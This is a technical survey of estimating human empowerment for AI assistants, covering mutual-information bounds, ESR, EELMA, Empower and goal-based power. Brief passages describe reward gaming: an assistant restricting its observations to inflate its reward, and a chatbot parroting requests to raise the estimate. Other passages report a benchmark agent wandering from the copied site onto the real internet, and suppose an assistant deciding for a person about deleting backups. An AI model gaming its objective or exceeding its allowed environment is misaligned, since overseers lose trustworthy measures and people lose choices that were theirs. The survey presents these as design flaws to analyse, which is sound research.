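With a batch of 256 examples, the estimate of influence cannot exceed 8 bits. Someone with 20 independent on-off switches can set them in 1,048,576 ways and so has 20 bits of influence. Raising the ceiling to that value would take a batch of about a million examples. Even then, some decoys would match the true pattern by chance, which would limit the best score to about 19.2 bits.

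If an assistant using a batch of 256 disabled eight of the 20 switches, the person would go from about a million possible patterns to 4,096, but the best possible score would only fall from 8.00 bits to 7.94. This is because the true pattern is still easy to pick out of the batch when there are 4,096 possibilities.

One can train the network on small batches and use a large one only for the final measurement because, as Poole and colleagues point out, the best scoring function is the same for every batch size. For a batch of a million examples, a network that converts actions and states into vectors separately and then multiplies them needs two million conversions, while a network that has to process each pair together needs a trillion evaluations. With some other bounds, Poole and colleagues generally got worse estimates from separate vectors, but the contrastive score was less sensitive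 to this choice.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a similar limit applies to any method that offers a guarantee without making assumptions about the data. Suppose that a method takes $N$ examples and returns a number that, whatever distribution they come from, is no greater than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for 50 examples or more, and again for any distribution, that number is at most

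$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

at least 96% of the time. In bits, the limit is about 27 for a thousand examples and 47 for a million. To guarantee the 100 bits of a person with 100 independent switches, a method would need more than 90 trillion examples.

The proof relies on how rarely outcomes repeat. Suppose an observer records a thousand different outcomes. The observer can't tell whether they came from a trillion equally likely possibilities or only 100 million, since a thousand draws from 100 million include a repeat only about one time in 200. A guaranteed lower bound has to be correct for 100 million possibilities, so it can hardly ever exceed 26.6 bits, even when there are a trillion. McAllester and Stratos construct a similarly hard-to-distinguish alternative for any distribution.

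This limit is less strict than the contrastive ceiling, which would cap the estimate from a batch of a thousand at about 10 bits. It also doesn't apply if one can make assumptions. For instance, someone who knows that the 20 switches work independently can test each one separately with a few examples and add up the results. An assistant could take such knowledge from its world model, but the guarantee would then depend on the model being right.

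Another way to avoid the limit is to give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, as with the pair of forward models described earlier. They tested this on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using 128 examples in each training step. When the true value was 153 bits, their estimate was 150, while the contrastive estimate was 7.0, exactly its ceiling. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers used the true value to tune every method and the data came from a simple distribution. On real text, the difference of entropies was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and about −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, where the right answer is close to zero.

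### Bias and variance

Some lower bounds have no ceiling at any batch size but are much less stable. One that Poole and colleagues examined is, in nats,

$$I(A;S) \;\ge\; E_{\text{real pairs}}\big[f(a,s)\big] - \tfrac{1}{e}\,E_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\big[e^{f(a,s)}\big].$$

With the best possible $f$, the right side equals the true mutual information. The second average is hard to estimate because very rare pairs can dominate it. With 20 switches, the true value is 13.9 nats. A mismatched pair fits by chance about once in a million, so a sample of 1,000 pairs almost never contains such a match, and without one the estimate is 1 nat too high. About one sample in a thousand does contain a match, and its estimate is roughly −1,034 nats. The errors cancel on average, but an assistant learning from this estimate would occasionally receive an enormous and meaningless penalty.

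Poole and colleagues compared the bounds on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with a batch of 64. The contrastive score was steady but levelled off at its ceiling of 6 bits. The bound described above was competitive on average but fluctuated widely. They also designed a family of bounds between the two, in which a setting $\alpha$ raises the ceiling to $\log_2(K/\alpha)$ for batch size $K$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01, which allows 12.6 bits, gave the best estimates when the relation between the variables was nonlinear. No method had both low bias and low variance when the true information was high and the batch was small.

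Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that the variance of some estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators failed basic consistency tests. For example, the information for two unrelated panels of switches should be the sum of the information for each, but the estimates did not always add up.

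### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods can exceed the contrastive ceiling, but their estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. Ryu and colleagues add a case to the classification task in which every candidate is a decoy. In the original task, only the ratios between an action's scores $e^{f}$ matter. When the network must also detect that no candidate is right, the size of the scores matters too, and they can serve as estimates of $p(s \mid a)/p(s)$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real pairs gives mutual information. With a batch of 64, the method tracked true values of 2 to 10 bits more closely than competing methods did on Gaussian data, images of digits and numerical representations of film reviews, though its estimates can be too high as well as too low.

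*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that neural estimates of mutual information can be reliable if a small number of hidden quantities account for all the dependence between the variables. The method worked well with 500 measured dimensions and as few as 256 examples. It repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to check whether the result depends on sample size, then gives a confidence interval or marks the estimate as unreliable. An assistant could use this check to avoid acting on unreliable estimates. It is unknown whether a person's influence on their surroundings can usually be described by so few quantities.

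Methods based on diffusion models, the kind of network often used to generate images, also have no ceiling, but Abdelaleem and colleagues say these methods need a lot of data and computation. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested six estimators of different kinds and found that none was best everywhere. One of the basic obstacles they list is that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the true information. An assistant's designer would therefore have to choose an estimator without knowing which one suits the person's situation, since benchmarks can score estimators only on problems with known answers.

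### Training the assistant

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It measures effective empowerment. At each moment, the quantity of interest is

$$I(A_h; S^+ \mid s),$$

the information between the person's current action and a state $S^+$ at a random later time. The objective adds up these amounts along the whole course of events, with a lower weight on later moments.

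A single contrastive network would not measure this, because the decoys in a batch come from many different situations. If a person is in the kitchen, the network can rule out a future in the garden without looking at the person's action. ESR therefore compares predictions with and without the action. It learns three vectors:

- $\phi(s,a_r,a_h)$ represents the current state and both agents' actions.
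- $\phi'(s,a_r)$ represents the same situation without the person's action.
- $\psi(g)$ represents a possible future state $g$.

Two contrastive tasks train them, one matching $\phi$ with $\psi$ and the other matching $\phi'$ with $\psi$. In each task the network has to pick the right future for a situation and also the right situation for a future. If training succeeds, the products of the vectors are

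$$\phi(s,a_r,a_h)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g \mid s,a_r,a_h)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a_r)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g \mid s,a_r)}{C_2\,P(g)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The assistant's reward is the difference,

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a_r,a_h) - \phi'(s,a_r)\big)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g \mid s,a_r,a_h)}{P(g \mid s,a_r)} + \ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

This reward is positive when knowing the person's action makes the future that occurred easier to predict. Suppose a person turns left or right equally often, and each turn leads to a different room. Knowing the turn doubles the probability of the room, so the reward is $\ln 2$, or 1 bit, apart from the constant. If the assistant has blocked the left door, both turns lead to the same room and the reward is zero.

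Training repeats a cycle:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the system records the states and both agents' actions.
2. The system draws a batch of recorded moments, pairs each with a later state, and updates the vectors.
3. It calculates the rewards and uses reinforcement learning to improve the assistant's policy.

The ceiling does not apply directly to ESR's reward, which uses the learned ratios and not the contrastive scores. This matters because a network can reach the ceiling on those scores just by recognising the situation. If there are thousands of distinguishable situations, a batch of 256 could push the scores with and without the person's action close to 8 bits, leaving almost no difference between them. The ratios can in principle be as large as necessary, but once a network picks the right future with near certainty, further training does little to teach it whether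 the true ratio is a thousand or a million. Very large amounts of influence may therefore still be hard to tell apart.

The reward is also not a lower bound because, as with the pair of forward models, the difference becomes too large if the network without the person's action predicts badly. The unknown constant doesn't affect which policy is best as long as the assistant can't change how long an episode lasts. If it could, a positive constant would reward it for prolonging the episode and a negative one for cutting it short.

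### What discounting replaces

For each recorded moment, ESR samples a later state. The number of steps ahead follows a geometric distribution set by the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state is 10 steps ahead on average, about 10% of samples are more than 22 steps ahead, and about 0.5% are more than 50. ESR needs only one action and one later state for each moment, not a list of possible action sequences, so its computation doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon.

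The reward at each moment counts only the current action, which limits it to 2.32 bits when there are five possible actions, however far ahead the later state lies. On the empty grid, a person's choice of a 20-step sequence carries 9.7 bits. ESR partly makes up for this limit by adding the rewards over time, but the total depends on what the person goes on to do and doesn't correspond to a number of distinct outcomes.

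Distant options also get little weight. Suppose a person can catch a train that leaves in 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, only about one draw in 200 falls after the departure, so an assistant that blocked the platform would hardly change the current estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 60% of the draws would fall after it. But by then the person would have made many other choices, and the current action would often carry little information about where they ended up.

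The assistant maximises the discounted sum of rewards, so it has a reason to prepare for influence that the person will have later. It performed far worse with a discount factor of zero, where it considered only the current reward, than with 0.9.

### The theorem about reward

Influence is useful to a person only if it helps them get what they want. The paper presents what its authors believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the discounted effective empowerment in nats, and $J$ the person's average discounted reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The theorem states that, when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

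$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J, \qquad \text{or} \qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so a higher $\beta$ means they choose better actions more reliably. If $\beta$ is 10 and the effective empowerment is 1 nat, the average reward is at least 0.27. If $\beta$ is 100 instead, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.027. The theorem's lower bound is therefore smaller for people who are better at choosing, although they would normally earn more reward.

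It rests on these assumptions:

- The person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely.
- The world is ergodic, meaning that the person can eventually reach every state.
- The horizon is close to infinite.
- The person's errors are random in the way that $\beta$ describes.

None of these reward distributions fits real people well. Almost everyone cares more about their family's safety than about the exact arrangement of gravel on a path, but a detailed world model contains far more states that differ in the gravel than in the family's safety. The paper says that other reward distributions would need a correction term that favours states people are more likely to want. Calculating that term would require information about people's goals, which the method was meant to do without.

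The ergodicity assumption fails whenever someone dies, burns a letter or sells a house they can't buy back. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible losses, which are among the main reasons to protect a person's options. The paper notes that the assumption holds automatically if the world keeps restarting from a random state, as a game can. A human life is also finite, and the theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be. The description of errors in terms of $\beta$ is the kind of human model that Du and colleagues criticised. ESR's guarantee depends on such a model, although ESR itself can run without one.

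The proof also treats influence differently from the reasoning that motivated the method. In the limit of an infinite horizon, no single action affects the distribution of later states, because the person has unlimited time to go elsewhere. An action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals the person's goal, which determines where they will spend their time. For example, someone who walks towards a library today may well be in one next year, though not because of today's walk. The proof bounds this information about the goal and then relates it to reward.

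One step of the proof also needs checking, namely that the information between the person's reward function and their actions is at most $(\beta/e)^2$ times the square of their expected value. Suppose there are two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each equally likely to be the better one. If $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better action 73% of the time. The information is then 0.11 nats, which exceeds the claimed maximum of 0.07. The argument for the theorem is therefore incomplete, though the theorem may still be true under its full assumptions.

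### Results in the gridworld and in Overcooked

The researchers first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' block-moving grid, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks, and ran each experiment 20 times. They compared ESR with AvE, with two methods that infer the person's goal or reward, and with an assistant that acted at random.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually earned the person similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did clearly better, while AvE did worse than the random assistant. The goal-inference method failed on all but the easiest version, even though it had access to a model of the world. The paper shows these results as learning curves without listing the values. It also doesn't explain how the simulated person chose moves, so it is hard to judge how much the results depend on this. In a separate test, leaving the assistant's own action out of the vectors slowed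 learning, especially with many blocks.

The second set of tests used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. The assistant received image-like observations. Its partner was a network that earlier researchers had trained to imitate recorded human play. The assistant trained with ESR never received the game's score, which the researchers used only to evaluate the results.

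| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored 21%, 40% and 32% more than the random assistant in the three kitchens. These gains are worthwhile, but the other baselines were weak. Reward inference was barely better than the random assistant in one kitchen and much worse in another, and AvE never beat the random assistant. The table doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the game's score, which would show how much ESR loses by ignoring the goal. The result for Coordination Ring comes from only five training runs.

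In one reported episode in that kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. This made the partner's action matter more, although filling a second, nearly full pot might have produced a soup sooner. The assistant's choice is attractive if the partner had a reason to start a new pot, but if the partner had overlooked the nearly full one, it made the mistake more consequential.

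The researchers didn't check the reward's size in bits against exact values. They also didn't test ESR with real people, who might change their behaviour in response to the assistant or stop cooperating while it learned by trial and error.

The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and to share the person's view of the state. The paper warns that an assistant could exploit this by restricting its own observations. Suppose an assistant stops recording the sky but still records whether the street is wet later. The person's decision to take an umbrella would then predict a wet street, and the reward would rise as if the person had made it rain.

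## Measuring influence in text and code

When a person writes an email or a program, the state is the text so far and each action adds to it. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible passages of 20 tokens, far too many to list. Passages with almost no words in common can also mean the same thing, and adding a "not" can reverse a passage's meaning. Two methods from 2025 apply effective empowerment to text. EELMA estimates how much an AI agent's actions influence what it later observes, while Empower trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer.

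### Comparing texts through embeddings

EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) starts from logs of a language model working on tasks, such as finding a price on a shopping website. The logs contain observations, such as the text of a web page, and the model's actions, such as a command to click a link. A pretrained text encoder converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings should be close together. A small network then reduces each embedding to 32 numbers.

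From there the method works like ESR, with batches of 256 examples. It makes one contrastive comparison with the agent's action and one without it, and the estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Like ESR's estimate, this one is not a guaranteed lower bound and may be off by an unknown constant.

### Checks against direct counting

EELMA's developers checked it in two text-based games. In one, the agent walks around a 5-by-5 grid with four movable boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The developers counted how often each action led to each later state and calculated the mutual information from these counts. Counting can work well for the Tower of Hanoi, which has only 81 arrangements, but it gives only rough estimates for the grid, which has more than six million.

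EELMA's typical error (the root mean square over states) was 0.056 bits on the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. These errors were roughly half the average values from counting, which were about 0.13 and 0.30 bits.

The developers then had a language model rewrite each observation in varied wording. On the grid, the average from direct counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011, because a sentence that appears only once in the logs has only one recorded action, which leaves nothing to compare it with. EELMA gave 0.155 bits, close to the original value. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, EELMA's average fell to 0.025 bits, compared with 0.295 from counting the original states. This gap of 0.27 bits is inconsistent with the typical error of only 0.127 bits that the same paper gives elsewhere for this test, unless the calculations weight states differently.

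The choice of encoder also affected accuracy. On the reworded grid, three encoders had typical errors of 0.034, 0.045 and 0.054 bits, and the smallest was the most accurate. Keeping one encoder fixed instead of adapting it slightly to the task doubled its error to 0.107 bits. Retraining all of it made training collapse.

To avoid this work, the developers tried asking a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, how much influence an agent has. They report that it overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25. But their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, not a number of bits, so the comparison is not very informative. A fairer test would have checked whether the model ranked the states correctly.

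### Influence and task success

The developers also applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents perform tasks on copies of real websites. They compared four language models from 2024 and 2025 on four sites. On three of the sites, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best simpler measure, the entropy of the pages visited.

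The reward was higher when an agent finished a task in fewer steps, so these correlations are not quite correlations with success. The results for three of the models on the copy of Reddit show the difference:

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for steps | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |

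Of the three models, o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest estimated empowerment. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the tasks but had a fairly high estimate. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the copied site for the real internet, where its actions led to many different but irrelevant pages.

A customer-service benchmark produced a similar problem. In its airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In its retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models made a wider variety of invalid requests, and each request produced its own error message. The estimate counts these messages as different outcomes because their text differs, although none of them helps the customer.

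EELMA was better at detecting important moments. In one test, an agent had to find a password and log in before it could administer a shop. Its estimated influence averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Influence cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. The developers suggest that EELMA could flag agents that are gaining more access than they should.

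### From agents to people

All of these figures describe what an AI agent did. When the developers removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate for the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, although the disks, rods and rules were the same. A person's score would likewise fall when they were tired, whatever their assistant did.

To measure a person's influence, the logs would have to record the person's actions and their consequences. Both comparisons would also have to include the assistant's action, as they do in ESR, to separate the person's effect from the assistant's. The grid experiments used 1,600 recorded runs, and according to the developers, their estimates stabilize with about half of the data. Few people repeat a task 800 times, so an assistant would have to pool data from different tasks or different people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure based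 on goals, which would also require knowing which goal the person was pursuing in each stretch of the log and which goals were achieved.

An assistant that writes part of the text can also distort the measurement. Suppose a chatbot starts every reply by repeating the person's request and then always gives the same useless answer. The later text depends heavily on what the person wrote, so the estimate would be high. Rewarding the chatbot for a higher estimate would encourage it to repeat more.

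### Training an assistant to stop

Empower, the method of Ellis and colleagues, avoids estimating the effect of actions on later states. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and has a language model calculate how likely the text after the cut was. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation that is still sufficiently predictable, and to stop there. If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability, the length of that continuation is

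$$i^* = \max\{i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\}.$$

The probability of the whole continuation must stay above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first four together have a probability of 0.83, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.41. A threshold $\eta$ of 0.32 requires a probability above 0.80, so the training example ends after the fourth token, and the assistant learns to leave the fifth to the person.

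The rule adds up uncertainty over the whole continuation, so it doesn't always stop at a real choice. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a threshold of 0.32 ends the continuation after ten tokens, even without any decision to make. With a threshold of 4, which the researchers used in their study with people, the minimum probability is only 1 in 16, so a training example can run through three fifty-fifty choices before it ends.

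### Entropy as an upper bound

Ellis and colleagues justify the rule by relating it to effective empowerment. Let $A_h$ be the next token the person writes and $S^+$ the later text. Then

$$I(A_h;S^+ \mid s) = H(A_h \mid s) - H(A_h \mid S^+, s) \;\le\; H(A_h \mid s),$$

because the entropy subtracted in the middle cannot be negative. The person's influence is therefore at most the uncertainty about what they will write next. If a token is almost certain, its effective empowerment is almost zero, and the assistant can write it without taking away much influence of this kind.

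The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so $S^+$ is the next state and the method doesn't have to predict any further ahead. They estimate the entropy from a single example, as $-\log_2$ of the probability the language model gave to the token that came next. This estimate is correct on average if the model's probabilities are right, but it can be far off in any one case. For example, if someone choosing between two options picks the first 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the estimate is 0.01 bits when they pick the first and 6.64 bits when they pick the second.

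The upper bound supports only the part of the rule that has the assistant write predictable text, because a low bound means that effective influence is low. Influence can still be low when the bound is high, so a high bound doesn't guarantee that the assistant stops where the person's decision matters.

How loose the bound is depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the exact text just after the person types, it contains the token they typed, so no uncertainty about the token remains and influence equals entropy. Every unpredictable token then counts in full as influence, including the choice between "big" and "large". If the outcome is what the finished program does, many different tokens lead to the same result, so the entropy can be much greater than the influence.

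### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, which language models wrote, although the method is meant for text written by people. Another language model then acted as the programmer on 554 new problems. In each round, this model accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own.

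The table compares Empower with the best of several alternatives, including untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens. It shows the share of problems where the final program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
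| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every combination, but its two-point lead in the fifth row could easily be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about two points. The paper's first version claimed an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on the next tokens. Its tables show a gain of about that size for only one combination. The abstract of the version at ICML, a machine learning conference, omits the number.

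Acceptance rate was a poor measure of success. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower but led to fewer correct programs. Empower also came first on a score that deducts points for the text the programmer has to read and write.

The simulation probably favoured cautious assistants, because the simulated programmer was told that it could not change code it had already written. A bad line it accepted therefore stayed in the program, whereas a person could have deleted it. The tables also don't include results for the simulated programmers working alone, so it is unclear whether the weaker assistants helped or made the results worse.

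### The study with people

Eighteen people took part in a double-blind study. Each received a Python problem, which was to simulate either a player on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual keys. They worked on it for up to 25 minutes without an assistant, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose these two assistants after a pilot study.

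Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015, one-sided). A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference for the other assistant, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Participants also chose Empower's suggestions as more relevant by 11 to 7, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31% (p = 0.0002). This p-value is about what one gets by treating the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. It probably overstates the certainty, because each participant saw hundreds of suggestions. Empower made 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant made 333, so participants accepted fewer of Empower's in total, about 17 per person compared with 21.

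Participants later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from Empower and 12.91 from the other assistant. However, Empower's suggestions were about half as long, at 43.6 characters compared with 82.2. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted a larger share of Empower's text, about 22% compared with 16%. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

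This is reasonable evidence that people prefer an assistant that makes fewer and shorter suggestions. It is weaker evidence for the theory behind Empower, because the study didn't include an assistant that stopped equally often at arbitrary points. The researchers also didn't measure influence in bits or report whether the participants solved more of the problem.

### Unpredictable words and important words

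Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable and 16 names are equally likely. The entropy is 4 bits, but the program will run the same way whichever name they choose. A few lines later they must decide whether a loop includes the last item in a list. Nine programmers in ten would include it, so the entropy is only 0.47 bits, yet the wrong choice could lose a customer's order. With a threshold of 0.32, Empower would stop before the name but could write the usual version of the loop without stopping.

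*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is a practical problem. In its experiment, thirty programmers corrected code written by Codex, an early code-writing model, in three conditions: with no highlighting, with highlighting of the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and with highlighting of the tokens that people were most likely to edit. Compared with no highlighting, marking the low-probability tokens didn't help, but marking the tokens likely to be edited helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes. In one example, the low-probability token was a harmless function name, while the real error was a 1 that should have been −1.

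Vasconcelos and colleagues learned which tokens people were likely to edit by first asking other programmers to correct the same pieces of code. This information wouldn't exist for a new program, so the experiment shows that better highlighting is useful but not how to produce it in general. Edits aren't quite the same as influence, though they indicate where a person's decision affects whether the program works.

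Measuring how much a token matters requires looking ahead to the text that could follow it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this for answers written by GPT-3.5, an older language model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each token they substituted the likely alternatives, had the model complete the answer many times from each one, and compared the final answers. They expected most substitutions to change only the wording, but some single tokens changed the final answer completely. In one case, the most likely final answer was the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until a token early in the reasoning. After that token, it was almost always Mia Sara. The choices that mattered included punctuation marks and whether to write "that" or "who".

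This approach takes a lot of computation. A 200-token answer with three alternatives at each token and 30 completions of each alternative would require 18,000 completions. It also measures how a token affects what GPT-3.5 writes next, whereas measuring a person's influence on a finished document would require completions that predict what that person would write next. Empower avoids this computation and the need for prediction because it doesn't look ahead, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish the variable name from the loop.

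A person may need to keep a choice even if it is very predictable. Suppose someone declines an offer to delete their backups 999 times in 1,000. The entropy of their answer is 0.011 bits, so an assistant following Empower's rule could learn to answer for them. But their potential empowerment is 1 bit, because they can decide whether the backups survive. The assistant would take that decision away on the one occasion when they wanted to delete the backups.

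### The language model as human model

Empower needs a model of the person, even though it doesn't infer their goal. This is the language model that calculates the probabilities, and Ellis and colleagues used the assistant itself before training. On average, the model's entropy estimate equals the person's true entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction. A poor model therefore makes the person's text seem less predictable than it is, and the assistant learns to stop too early.

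The researchers deliberately didn't show this model the programming problem, so it can predict only what usually follows the code so far. If its input included the task, such as sorting a list of names, it could predict many more of the next lines, and the assistant would learn to write more of the program. The person's measured influence would fall even though the person hadn't changed. If the model predicted the person perfectly, the entropy would be zero everywhere and the assistant would learn to write everything.

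How much Empower leaves to the person therefore depends on both the threshold and how well the model predicts text. A pretrained model's predictions also reflect what people usually write. If nearly everyone sorts a list from lowest to highest, the model may give that order a high probability, even when a programmer needs the reverse.

### When two texts count as the same outcome

In a grid, two states are different if the person stands in different cells. With text, someone has to choose how different two passages must be to count as different outcomes, and the measures in this section use different criteria. Empower's bound counts every difference between tokens. EELMA counts differences that its embeddings preserve. Bigelow and colleagues count only differences in the final answer, which they extract with another language model, and they suggest using embeddings for tasks without a final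 answer.

Counting exact text can overestimate a person's influence. Suppose two buttons both leave a lamp off, and the log has a differently worded sentence for each press. Each sentence then appears only once, after one button, so in the counts it identifies that button perfectly. If the person presses each button equally often, the estimate is 1 bit of influence, although the true value is zero.

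An embedding can avoid this by giving all of these sentences nearly the same numbers, but it may also merge outcomes whose difference matters. "The payment went through" and "the payment did not go through" share a subject and most of their words. If an encoder places them almost together, the estimate leaves out the decision to make the payment. Training on logs may separate them if both outcomes are common, but if the payment has never failed, the logs contain no example of failure for the networks to learn from.

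## Power computed as the ability to attain many goals

Every method so far needs a rule for which outcomes count as different, such as the cells of a grid, an amount of noise or a text embedding. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) use possible goals instead. An assistant takes a list of things a person might want, calculates the person's chance of attaining each one, and combines the chances into a single number, called individual power. The assistant doesn't have to work out which goal the person has. The same researchers revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Unlike empowerment, the measure accounts for human error, but it needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. The two papers report only one experiment, in a small grid with a locked door.

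### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is at the station. The person's capability for that goal is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma_h\, E\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma_h$ reduces the value of goals that take longer. The average covers chance, what the person would do if they had this goal, what the assistant would do, and what other people would do.

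The result is a discounted probability of success. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a person who is certain to reach the station in 10 steps has a capability of 0.90. If there is an even chance that the station is closed, the capability falls to 0.45.

Some goals, such as never entering a certain room, concern a whole course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include these by defining a goal as a set of paths. They discount up to the first step at which the path so far guarantees success.

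### From capabilities to bits

Individual power adds up the capabilities for all the goals in the goal family $\mathcal{G}_h$, after raising each to a power $\zeta$ (zeta):

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum is an effective number of goals. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that the person can attain for certain give $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If the chance of attaining each is 0.9, the sum is $0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62$, which is about 0.70 bits. (The earlier pair of buttons that work 90% of the time has an empowerment of 0.53 bits. The two measures are formally related, but they can rank situations differently.)

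The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Suppose one button produces outcome A or B by a coin toss, and another produces C or D the same way. If each outcome is a goal, the person has a capability of 0.5 for each of the four. With $\zeta = 1$, the sum is 2, the same as for two goals the person can reach with certainty. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is 1, so the person has 0 bits of power.

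Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ mainly because it makes the scale symmetric. A person who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, and one for whom each goal comes about with probability $1/k$, whatever they do, has $-\log_2 k$. This is a convenient convention, not evidence of how much people value reliability. (The revised theory requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so a person always has one goal attained and their power is never negative. For simplicity, the examples here leave that goal out.)

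### The axioms behind the formula

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives the formula from axioms, which are conditions that the researchers think a measure of power should meet. Under the first few, the names of goals don't matter, a higher capability always increases power, and an unattainable goal adds nothing. Under an independence axiom, if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its attainability does not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions imply that the measure must depend on a sum over goals.

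Three more axioms determine most of the rest of the formula. Reliability preference requires power to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Delay invariance requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when every capability is multiplied by the same factor. These two leave only $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ greater than 1. Composition additivity requires that if a person takes part in two unrelated activities and wants something from each, the bits of power from each add up, which leads to the logarithm.

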